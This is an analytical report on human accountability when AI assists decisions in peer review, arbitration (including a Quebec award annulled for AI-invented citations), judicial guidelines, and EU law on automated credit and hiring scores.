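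The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of these, 18,946 received it, and most of the rest of the selected reviews were already clear enough to need none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews before and after revision, human judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the researchers had picked reviews that adopted most of the suggestions. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews that had been selected for feedback. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

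This arrangement makes it relatively easy for a reviewer to remain answerable, because she must assess the paper before seeing any AI output, and the researchers designed the system to improve her points without adding new ones. But one of their examples shows that improving a point can be hard to distinguish from adding one. A reviewer had complained that a paper paid too little attention to visual tasks other than classification. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and she added both to her review word for word. A reviewer who asked a model for such questions at ICML would have broken Policy B.

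In this example, the reviewer's original comment, the suggestion and the revised comment are all on record, so anyone can see that the complaint was hers and the wording of the questions came from the system. The record doesn't show whether she thought the questions were worth asking or added them because it was easy.

### Who owns a judgment

Ye argues that this second question matters more for accountability than where the words came from. A reviewer can properly submit a model-generated objection if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it, and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. If she can't evaluate or explain it, no one owns the judgment, although she remains formally responsible for the review. Ye uses ICML's rejections to illustrate the limits of detection.

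Reviewers also have obligations to authors, however. Suppose an author requires Policy A because she doesn't want anyone to give her unpublished paper to a model. A reviewer who uploads it and then thinks hard about the model's objections may own every judgment in her review, but she has still broken her promise and ignored the author's wishes. Ye accepts that rules about AI use help set boundaries, but objects to relying on them to establish who stands behind a judgment.

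Ye's checkpoints require that a person be able to explain, endorse and correct a judgment. In peer review, they could cover judgments of a paper's novelty and weaknesses as well as the final recommendation. Conferences could treat AI help with language or with understanding the paper separately, because the reviewer still makes these judgments.

Ye doesn't say exactly how a conference would run a checkpoint. ICML's written final justification is fairly close to one, since the reviewer has to explain how she weighed the paper's strengths and weaknesses and whether the authors' reply changed her mind. But a model could write the justification too, so a short conversation would be a better test. The area chair could pick one weakness from the review and ask the reviewer where it appears in the paper and what would persuade her to withdraw it.

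ICML 2026 had roughly 80,000 reviews, so a ten-minute conversation about each would take more than 13,000 hours. Discussing a random 2% of them would take about 270 hours, and every reviewer would know that she might have to defend her review. Some reviewers might work out their reasons only after an area chair contacted them, so the conversation would be poor evidence of how they had reached their conclusions. It would still be useful, because a reviewer who couldn't find good reasons for an objection would have to withdraw it before it affected the decision.

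Ye's article is a position paper for a workshop and includes no trial of the checkpoints. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has designed an experiment in which some reviewers use a language model with minimal guidance and others use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which kind of guidance the reviewers had. The results could show which kind leads to better reviews, but someone would also have to question the reviewers to learn whether they take responsibility for their judgments.

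### Why people hide their use of AI

If reviewers said how they had used AI, area chairs could more easily choose whom to question. But Ye warns that people can lose professional credit by disclosing AI use, even when they have checked the work and stand behind it. The evidence comes from interviews that Xiao and colleagues conducted in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists there commonly used AI for drafting, summarising, translation and editing, but were often reluctant to discuss it with colleagues, who might see AI use as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards.

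Ye describes a "dark forest of effort" in which each person hides how she works and sees only others' finished work, so colleagues can't agree on which uses of AI are acceptable. A detailed record of AI use may make this worse if managers treat it as proof that someone did less work, because people will then switch to private tools that leave no record. Ye recommends letting people disclose AI use without immediate punishment and continuing to credit them for checking sources and taking final responsibility.

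Reviewers probably face a similar incentive, although journalists' experiences may not carry over directly. ICML's Policy A reviewers had a further reason to stay silent, because admitting any use would have meant admitting they had broken a rule. Some accepted responsibility after ICML caught them, and Agarwal and colleagues thanked them for it. But the penalties give future reviewers a reason to hide their use of AI more carefully, for instance by rewriting a model's review in their own words. Rewriting it might make them read it more closely, or it might only make the copying harder to detect.

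ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited use of AI. A reviewer who generates or edits any part of a review with a language model must disclose this and attach her original, self-written assessment and her exchanges with the model. An area chair can then compare what the reviewer thought with what she submitted. ICML's hidden phrases don't allow this comparison. However, the reviewer could have a model write the "original" assessment too. ICLR also encourages reviewers to consider not using a model at all, because the conference and the authors are much more interested in reviewers' unedited thoughts. A reviewer who expects an area chair to take her less seriously for using AI still has a reason not to disclose it.

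## AI-drafted arbitration awards in Quebec and the United States

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have it decided privately by a person they choose, the arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is binding, and a court can set it aside only on a few narrow grounds. A sole arbitrator's award should come from one person whom the parties can name, unlike a conference's decision on a paper, which involves many people.

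On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026 QCCS 1360). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

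### What the parties are owed

Parties can choose an arbitrator for her knowledge of the field, her experience or her availability. In the Quebec case, they had to choose from an agreed list of ten names. The judge, Martin Sheehan, considered it obvious that parties who choose someone can expect that person to make the decision. If someone they had not chosen wrote an equally competent award, the parties would still not have received what they agreed to.

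Sheehan also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding. He quoted a remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that people who judge disputes often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who reaches a conclusion and gets the reasons from elsewhere skips this test. Quebec law also requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, and the Court of Appeal has held that they must not discuss a pending decision with outsiders, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

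Under a general legal principle, someone entrusted with a decision can't pass it on without permission, but they can get help with it. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks, translators and notes from the parties' lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for what the award says. He quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who sees the issue as partly whether the court that decided a case has itself given an acceptable justification. It isn't enough that a party or a commentator could supply one. Likewise, a reason a colleague thinks of afterwards wouldn't help the loan officer answer for her refusal.

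Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* compares five sets of guidance on AI from arbitration bodies and finds that all of them forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision. The strictest, from the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center, forbids them to delegate "any part of their personal mandate". The American Arbitration Association encourages arbitrators to use AI but tells them not to delegate their reasoned judgment.

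### A claim for C$1,225,000 and a 90-day limit

The Centre de Santé Osman provides accommodation and care for adults under agreements with a public health authority in Montreal. It claimed about C$1,225,000 for places it said it had kept available before its first resident arrived in July 2022. A national agreement negotiated by Osman's association, ARIHQ, gave Osman 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The authority and the association could extend this deadline only if both consented in writing.

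The authority said it gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, so the 90 days ended on 1 February 2022. The association sent its notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years later. The authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as late without deciding whether it owed the money. He heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August.

Osman and its association asked the Cour supérieure du Québec to annul the award on two grounds. The first was public order, meaning the fundamental rules that private agreements can't override. Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to agree on a limitation period other than the legal one, which is three years for a breach of contract. They argued that the 90-day clause broke this rule.

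Sheehan rejected this ground. A court can't annul an award because the arbitrator misread the law, even a mandatory law. It can ask only whether the result itself conflicts with public order. He also found that the clause didn't set a limitation period, because it required notice before any right to sue arose. In 2012, the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar clause in a construction contract, which required the contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

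There was therefore real case law that supported the arbitrator's result. He didn't rely on it.

### The authorities that did not exist

The second ground was that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, because AI appeared to have written the award. The health authority replied that Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure doesn't list AI use as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but the code does list failure to follow the arbitral procedure, and he held that this procedure includes how the arbitrator reaches a decision after the hearing. The court then checked the sources that the arbitrator's own legal reasoning relied on.

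| Source cited in the award | What the court found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article attributed to Frédéric Bachand | Untraceable |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal decision on Montreal's blue-collar union | Doesn't exist; the reference number belongs to another case |
| A 2011 Superior Court decision, *Groleau* | Doesn't exist; the number belongs to another case |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal decision, *Tremblay* | Doesn't exist; the number belongs to another case |
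| A 2018 arbitration award accepting a 30-day limit in a contract | Doesn't exist; a real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by statute |

These five were the only authorities the arbitrator used to support his own reasoning. The others appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

The health authority objected that, without an expert witness, the court couldn't conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil court needs only to find that something is more likely than not, and that anyone could look up the reference numbers. Since all the cited authorities were "hallucinated", or invented by AI, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of reviewing the result.

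A minor procedural fault would not have been enough to annul the award, so Sheehan considered how serious this one was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the result. The invented decisions were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan found that the fault had probably had an important effect on the result, annulled the award, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He added that not every award with false references or AI-assisted drafting should be annulled, since the use of AI might be minimal or concern a less important point. The commentaries on the case don't mention an appeal.

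### What the false citations proved

Jeanniot later gave a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told the news service Global Arbitration Review that he had drafted the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without intending to change the substance, and had not checked them. In a comment under his name below Droit-inc's report on the judgment, *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), the poster likewise claims that Jeanniot wrote every line of the award alone, that the reasoning was complete before he added the references, and that failing to check them was not delegation. The poster also claims that Jeanniot's duty of discretion had prevented him from correcting the court's assumptions.

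The false citations would appear whether AI had written the whole award or only supplied the references, and the judgment cites no drafts, prompts or testimony about how the arbitrator worked. Its finding that he delegated the decision is therefore weaker than its finding that he failed to review the result. The second finding is stronger because nobody who had looked up the five authorities could have left them in.

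Even if the arbitrator's account is accurate, the tool may have supplied more than citations. The award includes descriptions of what the Court of Appeal supposedly "confirms" about clauses like this one and what distinctions it draws. If those descriptions came from the tool, so did part of the argument. If he wrote them first and looked for matching cases afterwards, he was reporting decisions he had never read. He might have been able to defend his conclusion from the contract alone, but not the reasons he gave the parties, because they referred to rulings that no court had made.

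His account does more to weaken the finding about the result. If he had already decided that the claim was late, better citations might not have changed the outcome, especially since the Court of Appeal's real decision supported it. But looking for real cases could have shown him a mistake. The award described the deadline as a forfeiture clause, which ends a right of action when time runs out. Sheehan noted that under Quebec law only legislation can create a forfeiture, so the contract's deadline wasn't one. A proper search might have corrected the arbitrator's reasoning without changing the result. The new arbitrator could also dismiss Osman's claim, relying on real law.

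Other countries might have treated the same award differently. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in a model law that many countries follow. Most courts applying the treaty's provision require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the award. In England, the losing party would have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently. Mayer Brown says the challenge could fail there if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations.

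### If every citation had been sound

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as hallucinations. Suppose a second arbitrator gives the whole file to a language model, which produces a clear award citing the Court of Appeal's real 2012 decision. She reads the first page and signs. She has delegated far more than Jeanniot says he did, but a court that checked her citations would find nothing wrong. Legal AI tools that match references against a database would remove fake citations as evidence of overreliance, while making it easier to delegate the decision.

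In 2025, a customer of the video-game company Valve asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator had handed his role to AI. The petition in *LaPaglia v. Valve* alleged that the award relied on untrue facts that appeared nowhere in the record. It also reported that ChatGPT had classified a passage from the award as probably AI-generated. These are one side's allegations. The first kind of evidence is much more valuable, because a court can compare the award with the record. As in peer review, software's classification of who wrote a passage is weak evidence of who made the judgment.

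The arbitrator's notes, early drafts and exchanges with the model could be direct evidence of whether she had reached a view before the model produced one, and whether she changed its draft. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. But the duty of secrecy, which helps to justify the rule against delegation, would probably make it hard for the losing party to see that record. An arbitrator who had done all the thinking herself might be unable to prove it, as Jeanniot's comment suggests.

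The arbitrator also has almost nobody to answer to once she has signed. A court asked to annul an award can't review whether her reasons are correct or even reasonable, so she can't be made to defend them. In Jeanniot's case, the court could examine the failure of reasoning because the false citations made it a procedural failure, but an award that cited real, weak authorities would have stood.

Two decisions of Canada's Federal Court, which the health authority cited in its defence, show what better evidence might look like. The applicants complained that officials had refused them using Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information from immigration files. Sheehan distinguished these cases because the evidence had shown that an officer made each decision. The immigration department also said that Chinook contains no AI and doesn't assess applications. This evidence was about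 how the officer and the tool divided the work, so it didn't depend on finding a mistake in the refusal.

An arbitration institution could similarly ask the arbitrator to record her provisional answer on each issue, and the documents she relied on, before she sees an AI draft. She would deposit this record with the institution, and a court could open it if a party later challenged the award. A determined arbitrator could get around this, as an ICLR reviewer could, but one who only wanted to save time would have to do some of the work first. The parties can also ask at the start how she intends to use AI, and question her understanding of the file at any hearing.

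American courts have so far concentrated on lawyers' duty to read what they cite and file, which is easier to test than whether an arbitrator reached her own decision. According to Mayer Brown, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers in March 2026 after finding at least two dozen false citations, and held that lawyers must personally read every authority they cite. In another case, a court sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read a brief his associate had prepared with an AI research tool. These rulings apply to lawyers, whose job is to argue for a client. An arbitrator could meet the same standard by reading every cited case and still let the model decide which side should win.

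### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

In November 2025, Mayer Brown reported that the American Arbitration Association had become the first major arbitration institution to offer an AI arbitrator. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* describes it as available for construction disputes between two parties, decided on documents alone and below a set value. A human arbitrator remains responsible for the award. The procedure works as follows:

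1. Both parties agree to use the AI Arbitrator.
2. The AI summarises their submissions, and the parties review the summaries.
3. A human arbitrator confirms the structure of the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award, which the human arbitrator may rewrite.

Suppose a builder claims payment for extra work, and the client replies that the contract required written approval. The builder says an email from the client's architect gave this approval. If the AI's summary leaves out the email, the builder has a strong reason to notice and have it put back. The loan officer had no one so motivated checking what the evaluator had read, and neither did most of the people in experiments on AI verdicts.

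The human arbitrator then confirms that the award should consider whether the contract required approval, whether the email gave it, and how much the extra work was worth. This step matters because a bad list of issues can lead to a bad decision, but it doesn't show whether the AI has decided those issues correctly. If the AI's draft finds that the architect had no power to approve extra work, the arbitrator has to read the contract and the email to know whether she agrees. The parties' review of the summaries can't help her with this, because it happens before the AI reaches that conclusion.

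The arbitrator sees the AI's analysis before she has to write anything of her own. This order matters because people in the experiments often gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong verdict. She also has no hearing where she might form an independent impression. Her power to rewrite the draft meets the third condition only if she also has enough time.

Mayer Brown describes the human review as mandatory, but neither it nor Arbitration Matters specifies how much the arbitrator must read or reports how often human arbitrators have changed the AI's conclusion. As at the bank, that rate would mean little unless a second person decided some of the same cases without seeing the AI's draft.

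Jeanniot's award failed in Quebec because the parties had agreed to one procedure and received another. That objection does not apply when both parties consent to an AI draft, and Arbitration Matters expects very little room to annul an award on this ground. But parties to the association's procedure have also agreed to a human review. If the human signs without reading the draft, the parties again receive less than they agreed to, and sound citations would hide this just as well.

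Consent also has legal limits. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, so two companies there might be unable to do without a human arbitrator even if both wanted to. Arbitration Matters adds that parties may not understand how an AI system reaches its conclusions, which weakens the claim that they have freely chosen it.

Consent also doesn't give anyone reasons for a decision. It can be fair to hold the builder to an award that no person fully considered, because by consenting he accepted that risk in return for a cheaper or quicker result. But if he asks why the email didn't count, the human arbitrator can answer for the award only if she has considered the question herself. The baker hasn't made this bargain, because the bank chose its evaluators without asking her.

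### Quebec's guidelines for judges

People who go to court usually can't choose their judge or agree to a private procedure, so they depend on rules that the courts set for themselves. In March 2026, La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited nonexistent case law. The Canadian Press, in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), reports that this added urgency for judges who were already preparing rules. The province's four chief judges signed the rules on 31 August, and the courts published them on 4 September as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

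Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to determine an outcome, assess evidence or credibility, interpret disputed facts, or write the reasons for a decision. They may use it to correct or translate their own text, to do some administrative work, and to find information in documents they supply. They must check everything it produces, and they remain fully responsible for the facts, quotations and authorities in their decisions, even when the tool introduced the error.

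Vernier (2026), in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »*, writes that the guidelines allow AI to help with descriptive selection, such as setting out who said what and in what order, but not with normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant or credible. A judge could therefore ask AI for a strictly descriptive summary of a witness's testimony but not for a list of its weaknesses.

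This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A summary that reduces three hours of testimony to two pages has to leave most of it out, and each omission implies that the omitted material mattered less. The guidelines require the judge to check any summary against her notes, the recording or the original document. She would catch a false statement fairly easily this way, but she would notice an omission only if she went through the testimony again with some care. The American Arbitration Association's procedure at least gives the parties a chance to notice what the summary of their case omits.

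The guidelines are firmly worded but advisory. The courts' press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations, intended especially for when no court has an approved and secure AI tool. They come with an eight-step form that judges can use to assess their own use of AI, and according to Vernier the form isn't binding either.

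They also don't require anyone to detect forbidden use. The Canadian Judicial Council has since made detection harder in one respect. The second edition of its national guidelines, published on 20 October 2026, replaced the 2024 edition that Sheehan had cited against delegation. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the new edition still bars AI from deciding questions of law or fact, but states that a judge's individual use of AI generally needs no disclosure. A litigant may then have no way to learn that a model summarised her evidence. But if the judge's reasons are legally wrong, a higher court can usually correct them on appeal, whoever or whatever produced them, which is a protection that parties to an arbitration mostly lack.

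The two sets of guidelines differ on whether judges may use AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence, which could help a judge check her own conclusions. The national edition allows this as a high-risk use that needs independent verification, but the Quebec guidelines rule out using AI to analyse facts or assess evidence. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer whose criticism appears in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (Vernier, 2026), agrees with the substance of the Quebec rules but argues that they waste AI's ability to find inconsistencies. He would have preferred compulsory training for judges before they use AI.

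His example is a good test of the rule against delegation. If a model flags that a witness gave two different dates, the judge can look up both passages and decide for herself whether the difference matters. She then has a reason she can check and explain. If the model also labels the witness unreliable, she may find it hard to set that judgment aside when she forms her own view of the witness's credibility.

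## Automated scores in credit and hiring under European law

Unlike parties to an arbitration, who can agree in advance to an AI draft, people who apply for loans or jobs usually have no say in who or what evaluates them, so they depend on general rules. In the European Union, the main ones are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts automated decisions about people, and the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that build or use AI systems. Suppose the baker's bank is in the EU and she trades in her own name, since the GDPR protects people, not companies.

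Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much harder for the bank to argue that a loan officer's click on "Confirm" takes the refusal of the baker's loan outside Article 22.

### A credit agency and a lender that could each blame the other

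SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

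The regional data protection authority took SCHUFA's side. OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges held that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. **There is a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
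2. **It is based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from OQ's personal data.
3. **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe her one, but it generally couldn't provide it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

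The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, because Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German law on scoring qualified as such a law. Whichever exception applies, the person must be able to have a human review the decision, give their point of view and contest the result.

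This later review may be more useful than the loan officer's confirmation because the baker can give the reviewer a specific objection to check, such as her claim that she made a payment recorded as missed. The loan officer had only the panel's verdict and no one to tell her what might be wrong with it.

### Measuring how strongly a lender relies on a score

As Verfassungsblog (2023) observed in a commentary on the judgment, the Court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The judges set no percentage and didn't ask how long bank staff spent on each file. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a score can count as an automated decision even if the person responsible has both formal and real power to decide otherwise.

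Suppose the loan officer confirms 98% of the refusals her panel recommends. The bank appears to rely strongly on the panel, but the figure doesn't show whether she can answer for those refusals. The CJEU's test concerns the score's influence on the decision, so a careful officer with an accurate panel could have good reasons for every refusal and still work under a system that the law treats as making automated decisions.

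SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas the baker's bank runs its own evaluators. The bank can't say that another company has the explanation, so the Court's worry about a gap applies less directly. The Court's reasoning about influence still seems to apply. If a low average from the panel almost always leads to refusal, it is hard to see why it should matter that the bank calculated the average itself.

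### Several evaluators in a chain

The judges considered one score and one lender, so applying their reasoning to several evaluators requires inference. The simplest approach is to ask, for each score, how often a low result leads to refusal, as the Wiesbaden court did for SCHUFA's.

Suppose the bank refuses 99% of applicants whose average is below 60, but only 70% of those whose cash flow score is below 60. Only the average then resembles SCHUFA's score. This legal test depends on how the bank uses a score in general. The causal "but for" test concerns a single application, and all four of the baker's scores meet it because a few more points on any one of them would have got her the loan.

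Whether an evaluator makes an automated decision can depend on the order in which the evaluators run. If the credit history evaluator runs first and the software refuses everyone who scores below 40, that score alone determines the outcome for those applicants. For the baker, who scored 52, the score is one of four contributions to the decision. The same evaluator would therefore make an automated decision about some applicants but only help prepare the decision about others.

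An evaluator that gives no score is harder to classify. It might summarise the application for the other evaluators and leave out the baker's largest order. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority compared AI systems that do preparatory work to credit agencies. But a bank can't measure the effect of omissions the way it can count how often low scores lead to refusals. The baker would probably have to challenge the final verdict and show that the summary had distorted it.

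Suppose four companies each supply a score, and a broker sells the bank the average. Each supplier could say that its score was only a quarter of the total. If courts accepted this from all four, nobody would legally have made the decision, which is the kind of gap the CJEU wanted to close. The better reading seems to be that the broker makes the decision when it produces the average, because the bank relies on that number. The broker chose the weights and can explain them, but it may not know why one supplier's evaluator gave the baker 48.

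### What the applicant must learn about her score

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

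An Austrian court held in 2019 that this didn't let CK understand her score. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. The score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

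CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she would need to check the score:

- the personal data that went into it;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held instead that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the system is complex. The explanation is meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, which she can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary applicant could not follow either.

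The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The bank could do something similar for the baker. Suppose her file shows two missed payments, and the credit history evaluator would have given her 60 instead of 52 if there had been only one. Her average would then have been (60 + 55 + 48 + 81) ÷ 4 = 61, and the bank would have approved the loan.

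The bank can't calculate this from a formula, because its evaluator is a language model. It would have to change the file, run the evaluator again, and repeat the test often enough to separate the effect of the payment from random variation. It also can't safely copy the reasons the model gave with the score. The Court asked for the principles actually applied, and a model's stated reasons can omit something that affected its score.

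Even from an accurate comparison, the baker would learn only that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan. Someone at the bank still has to justify giving a single payment so much weight when the bakery has healthy cash flow.

### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

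This also helps with the broker who doesn't know how a supplier reached its score. If the broker makes the automated decision, it owes the baker an intelligible explanation, and the complexity of its supply chain probably doesn't excuse it any more than the complexity of an algorithm would. It would need contracts requiring its suppliers to explain their scores to it, or at least to a regulator.

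The baker, the loan officer and a court need different things from the same record:

| | Baker | Loan officer | Regulator or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Understand the refusal and contest it | Decide whether to refuse the loan | Check whether the explanation is true |
| **What to show** | Which of her data counted, how they counted, and what would have changed the result | The file, every score with its reasons, the criteria, weights, dissent and known limits of the evaluators | Any of this material that the company withheld, including trade secrets |

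A loan officer needs something close to the detailed account that the Court thought unsuitable for CK. A single document for both the officer and the applicant will probably be too long for the applicant or not detailed enough for the officer. A short explanation is also harder to verify. CK could show that something was wrong partly because the score she had received contradicted the refusal, and most applicants won't have such an obvious clue.

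The CJEU indicated that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile behind the refusal. By the same reasoning, the baker could probably ask for all four of her scores as well as the explanation, since the scores are data about her. She would then see the 81 and could ask why it hadn't counted for more.

These rights belong to the applicant, not the person who checks the score. If a bank buys a score from another company, its officer may receive only a number, while the applicant can ask that company for an explanation. The officer who signs a refusal could then know less about the reasons for it than the applicant does.

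### How the AI Act divides the work of oversight

The AI Act gives the officer some of what she needs. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate job applicants as high-risk, and three of its articles on high-risk systems matter most here.

- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it.
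- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority", and to support them.
- **Article 86** lets a person who suffers a serious adverse decision ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover much of the access, competence and power that a person needs to answer for a verdict, but they are less definite about time. An officer with forty seconds per application arguably lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 also requires, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

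Article 86 is useful because it also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. If the loan officer considers the panel's scores carefully and then refuses the loan herself, Article 22 may not apply, but the baker can still ask what part the AI played. But the explanation comes from the bank, and Article 86 doesn't require the officer to give her own reasons. A compliance department could therefore write a clear letter even if she never opened the file.

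These duties don't apply yet. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both wanted to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and the National Law Review reported in July that it was in force. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk classification, so it probably won't help the baker much before December 2027 either.

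Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the European Commission has proposed loosening it in a separate part of the same package. Currently, a company can use the contract exception only if an automated decision is necessary. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that the proposal could make automation lawful simply because a company had designed its service around it. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns against weakening these rules.

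The Council agreed its position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026 (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026), but Parliament had not yet adopted one. Negotiations can start only once Parliament has adopted its position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the negotiations finish, Article 22 keeps the wording that the CJEU interpreted.

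### Making people aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that providers are the right party to hold this duty. A provider controls the screen a loan officer sees and the instructions that come with the system, but the bank controls her workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much she defers to the system.

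They argue that Article 26 should therefore oblige deployers to raise awareness of automation bias too, at least where deployers control its causes. They also fear that providers will think giving notice is enough to meet the duty. A line of text above the "Confirm" button could warn the officer about automation bias without making her more likely to open the file. In their view, the duty should call for measures that work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

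Proving a breach would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists to review working conditions, for instance by checking when an officer made her decisions. They suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures can change as researchers learn more.

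The wording could also lead providers to overcorrect. Since the Act names only the risk of trusting AI too much, a provider might design its system to encourage bank officers to reject its verdicts. Overturning good verdicts would harm both the bank and the applicants concerned.

Even effective oversight may not satisfy the GDPR. A bank could train its officers, give them authority and warn them about automation bias, and still rely on the score so strongly that the score counts as the decision. The AI Act covers how the provider and the bank set up the oversight, whereas the GDPR test in the SCHUFA judgment covers the whole process by which an applicant gets or is refused a loan.

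Hiring can also make it hard to know which standard the checker should apply. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider regards a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, though picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The recruiter isn't bound by that test, but she has to consider discrimination law, which depends more on context. She therefore needs to know more than how to read the provider's dashboard.

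### A recruiter placed as a second check

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* examines how a real hiring tool might fit into the work of a public-sector employer. The researchers interviewed staff, watched a demonstration and mapped what information each person receives before each decision. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer separately, and ranks them by the weighted sum of their scores.

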